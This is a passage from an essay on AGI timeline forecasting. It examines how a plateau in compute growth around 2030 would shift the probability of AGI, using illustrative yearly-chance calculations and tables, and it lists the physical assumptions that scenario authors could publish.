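The difference matters most when the plateau ends. If the agreement collapsed in 2036, the accumulated chips could make a takeoff extremely fast. Astral Codex Ten's main reason for not waiting much longer than a decade or two is the danger that the agreement will collapse. Another reason is that each side could use hidden chips for a secret project, which the authors estimate would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

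In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed restricting the supply of compute instead, which would also slow algorithmic progress. This would be a deliberate physical plateau, and the participant thought it could often gain 15 to 30 years. That estimate is plausible, since freezing compute from early 2026 in Kwa's model put near-complete automation of AI research 7 to about 40 years away. A freeze that began in 2030 would gain less because more research would already be automated.

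Another participant objected that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. A third replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found for progress up to 2023, but it is uncertain whether either figure would hold during a long plateau.

*AI 2040* is useful for thinking about what people could do with extra time. It gives little help in estimating how much time an accidental shortage of chips or power would provide, because no such shortage occurs in the story.

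### "Before about 2030 or much later"

Some forecasters build the plateau into the argument for early dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours made a similar argument in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work. The reasoning has four steps:

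1. AI has improved quickly because companies have rapidly increased compute and research effort.
2. They can't keep this up much beyond 2030, because they will run short of money, power, chips and researchers.
3. Progress will then be much slower.
4. So the chance of reaching AGI in any given year is high until about 2030 and low afterwards.

The second step is hard to dispute over a long enough period. Hobbs and colleagues cite figures showing that the cost of compute for the largest training runs rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, and that the power those runs use has risen 2.3-fold a year since 2011. If the largest run in 2026 costs $1 billion and draws 100 megawatts, then at those rates the largest in 2030 would cost $61 billion and draw 2.8 gigawatts, and the largest in 2034 would cost $3.8 trillion and draw 78 gigawatts. At least one of these trends has to slow before then, although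 the figures don't show whether that will happen in 2029 or 2032.

An example shows what the drop does to a forecast. Suppose AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, provided it hasn't arrived already, and a 4% chance in each later year. The probability that it arrives by the end of 2036 is:

1 − 0.85⁴ × 0.96⁶ = 59%

The percentages are illustrative.

| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2036 | Median date |
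|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | 48% | 80% | Spring 2031 |
| Drop after 2030 | 48% | 59% | Early 2032 |
| Drop after 2028 | 33% | 48% | Early 2038 |

The drop moves probability from the early 2030s to much later dates. The probability of AGI before 2030 is 48% with or without it. The case for the 15% has to come from elsewhere, though people sometimes take the argument as a reason to expect AGI soon. A forecaster who was 80% confident of AGI by 2036 and then accepts the argument should become less confident, rather than move the whole 80% into the years before 2030.

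The result also depends heavily on when growth ends. If the drop comes two years earlier, the probability for 2036 falls from 59% to 48%, and the median moves six years later. With a yearly chance of only 4%, probability accumulates so slowly that a small shortfall in 2030 takes a long time to make up. An early plateau therefore affects the forecast much more than the argument's slogan suggests.

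The three main objections can all be tested the same way. The next table assumes that the yearly chance of AGI is proportional to the speed of progress, that compute had been growing 2.6-fold a year, and that software accounted for half of the progress.

| After 2030 | Probability of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Growth continues as before | 80% |
| Chip production is flat, software keeps its old pace | 72% |
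| Growth continues until the end of 2032, then the yearly chance drops to 4% | 68% |
| The stock of chips is flat, software keeps its old pace | 68% |
| Chip production is flat, software slows in proportion | 60% |
| The stock of chips is flat, software stops too | 48% |

The first objection is that the stock of chips keeps growing after production levels off. If production stayed at its 2030 level and no chips wore out, the stock would grow 4.7-fold by the end of 2036. The yearly chance of AGI would fall from 15% to 8% in 2031, 5% in 2032 and about 2% by 2036. The total chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be 60%, almost the same as with a constant 4% a year after 2030. The objection is right that the yearly chance would fall gradually, but the 4% already allows for about this much growth in the stock. Anyone who proposes a lower figure must expect chips to wear out or production to fall.

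Critics can also argue that AI's revenue will pay for further expansion. Two more years of growth would raise the probability for 2036 from 59% to 68%. But revenue would extend the boom mainly in futures where AGI was already close and the extra growth was needed least. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, AI has probably improved more slowly than its investors hoped and earned less.

The strongest objection concerns software. If software kept improving at its old pace with a flat stock of chips, the probability would be 68%, and if it stopped improving, the probability would be 48%. The true figure is probably between the two, since software would keep improving for some years at a falling rate. If AI had taken over most research by 2030, progress could accelerate without new hardware, and the chance of AGI might rise after the drop in compute growth.

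The example ignores that four years without AGI would be evidence that it is harder to build than the forecaster thought, so the yearly chance should fall somewhat even if compute kept growing. The 80% is therefore too high for anyone who is unsure how hard the problem is, and the plateau explains less of the low probability in the 2030s than the example suggests.

If progress depends mainly on compute, AGI is still more likely in a year when compute grows quickly than in one when it grows slowly. That is a good reason to take the next few years seriously. It doesn't show that AGI must arrive either around 2030 or in the distant future, because the rapid growth would probably end gradually, at a date nobody knows, and better software would partly make up for the slowdown.

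### What a scenario should state

A reader can test a scenario's physical assumptions if the authors publish:

- the yearly supply and the installed stock of chips and power, in stated units, for at least five years after the story ends;
- the leading company's share of the world's compute, and how much of it goes to research;
- the limit they expect to take effect first, its date and its cause;
- how much software progress slows when compute growth halves;
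- whether lower AI revenue reduces the supply of compute in their model;
- which kinds of shortage their conditions exclude, and how likely those shortages are;
- the new dates if chip production, or power, stops growing one year before the takeoff begins.
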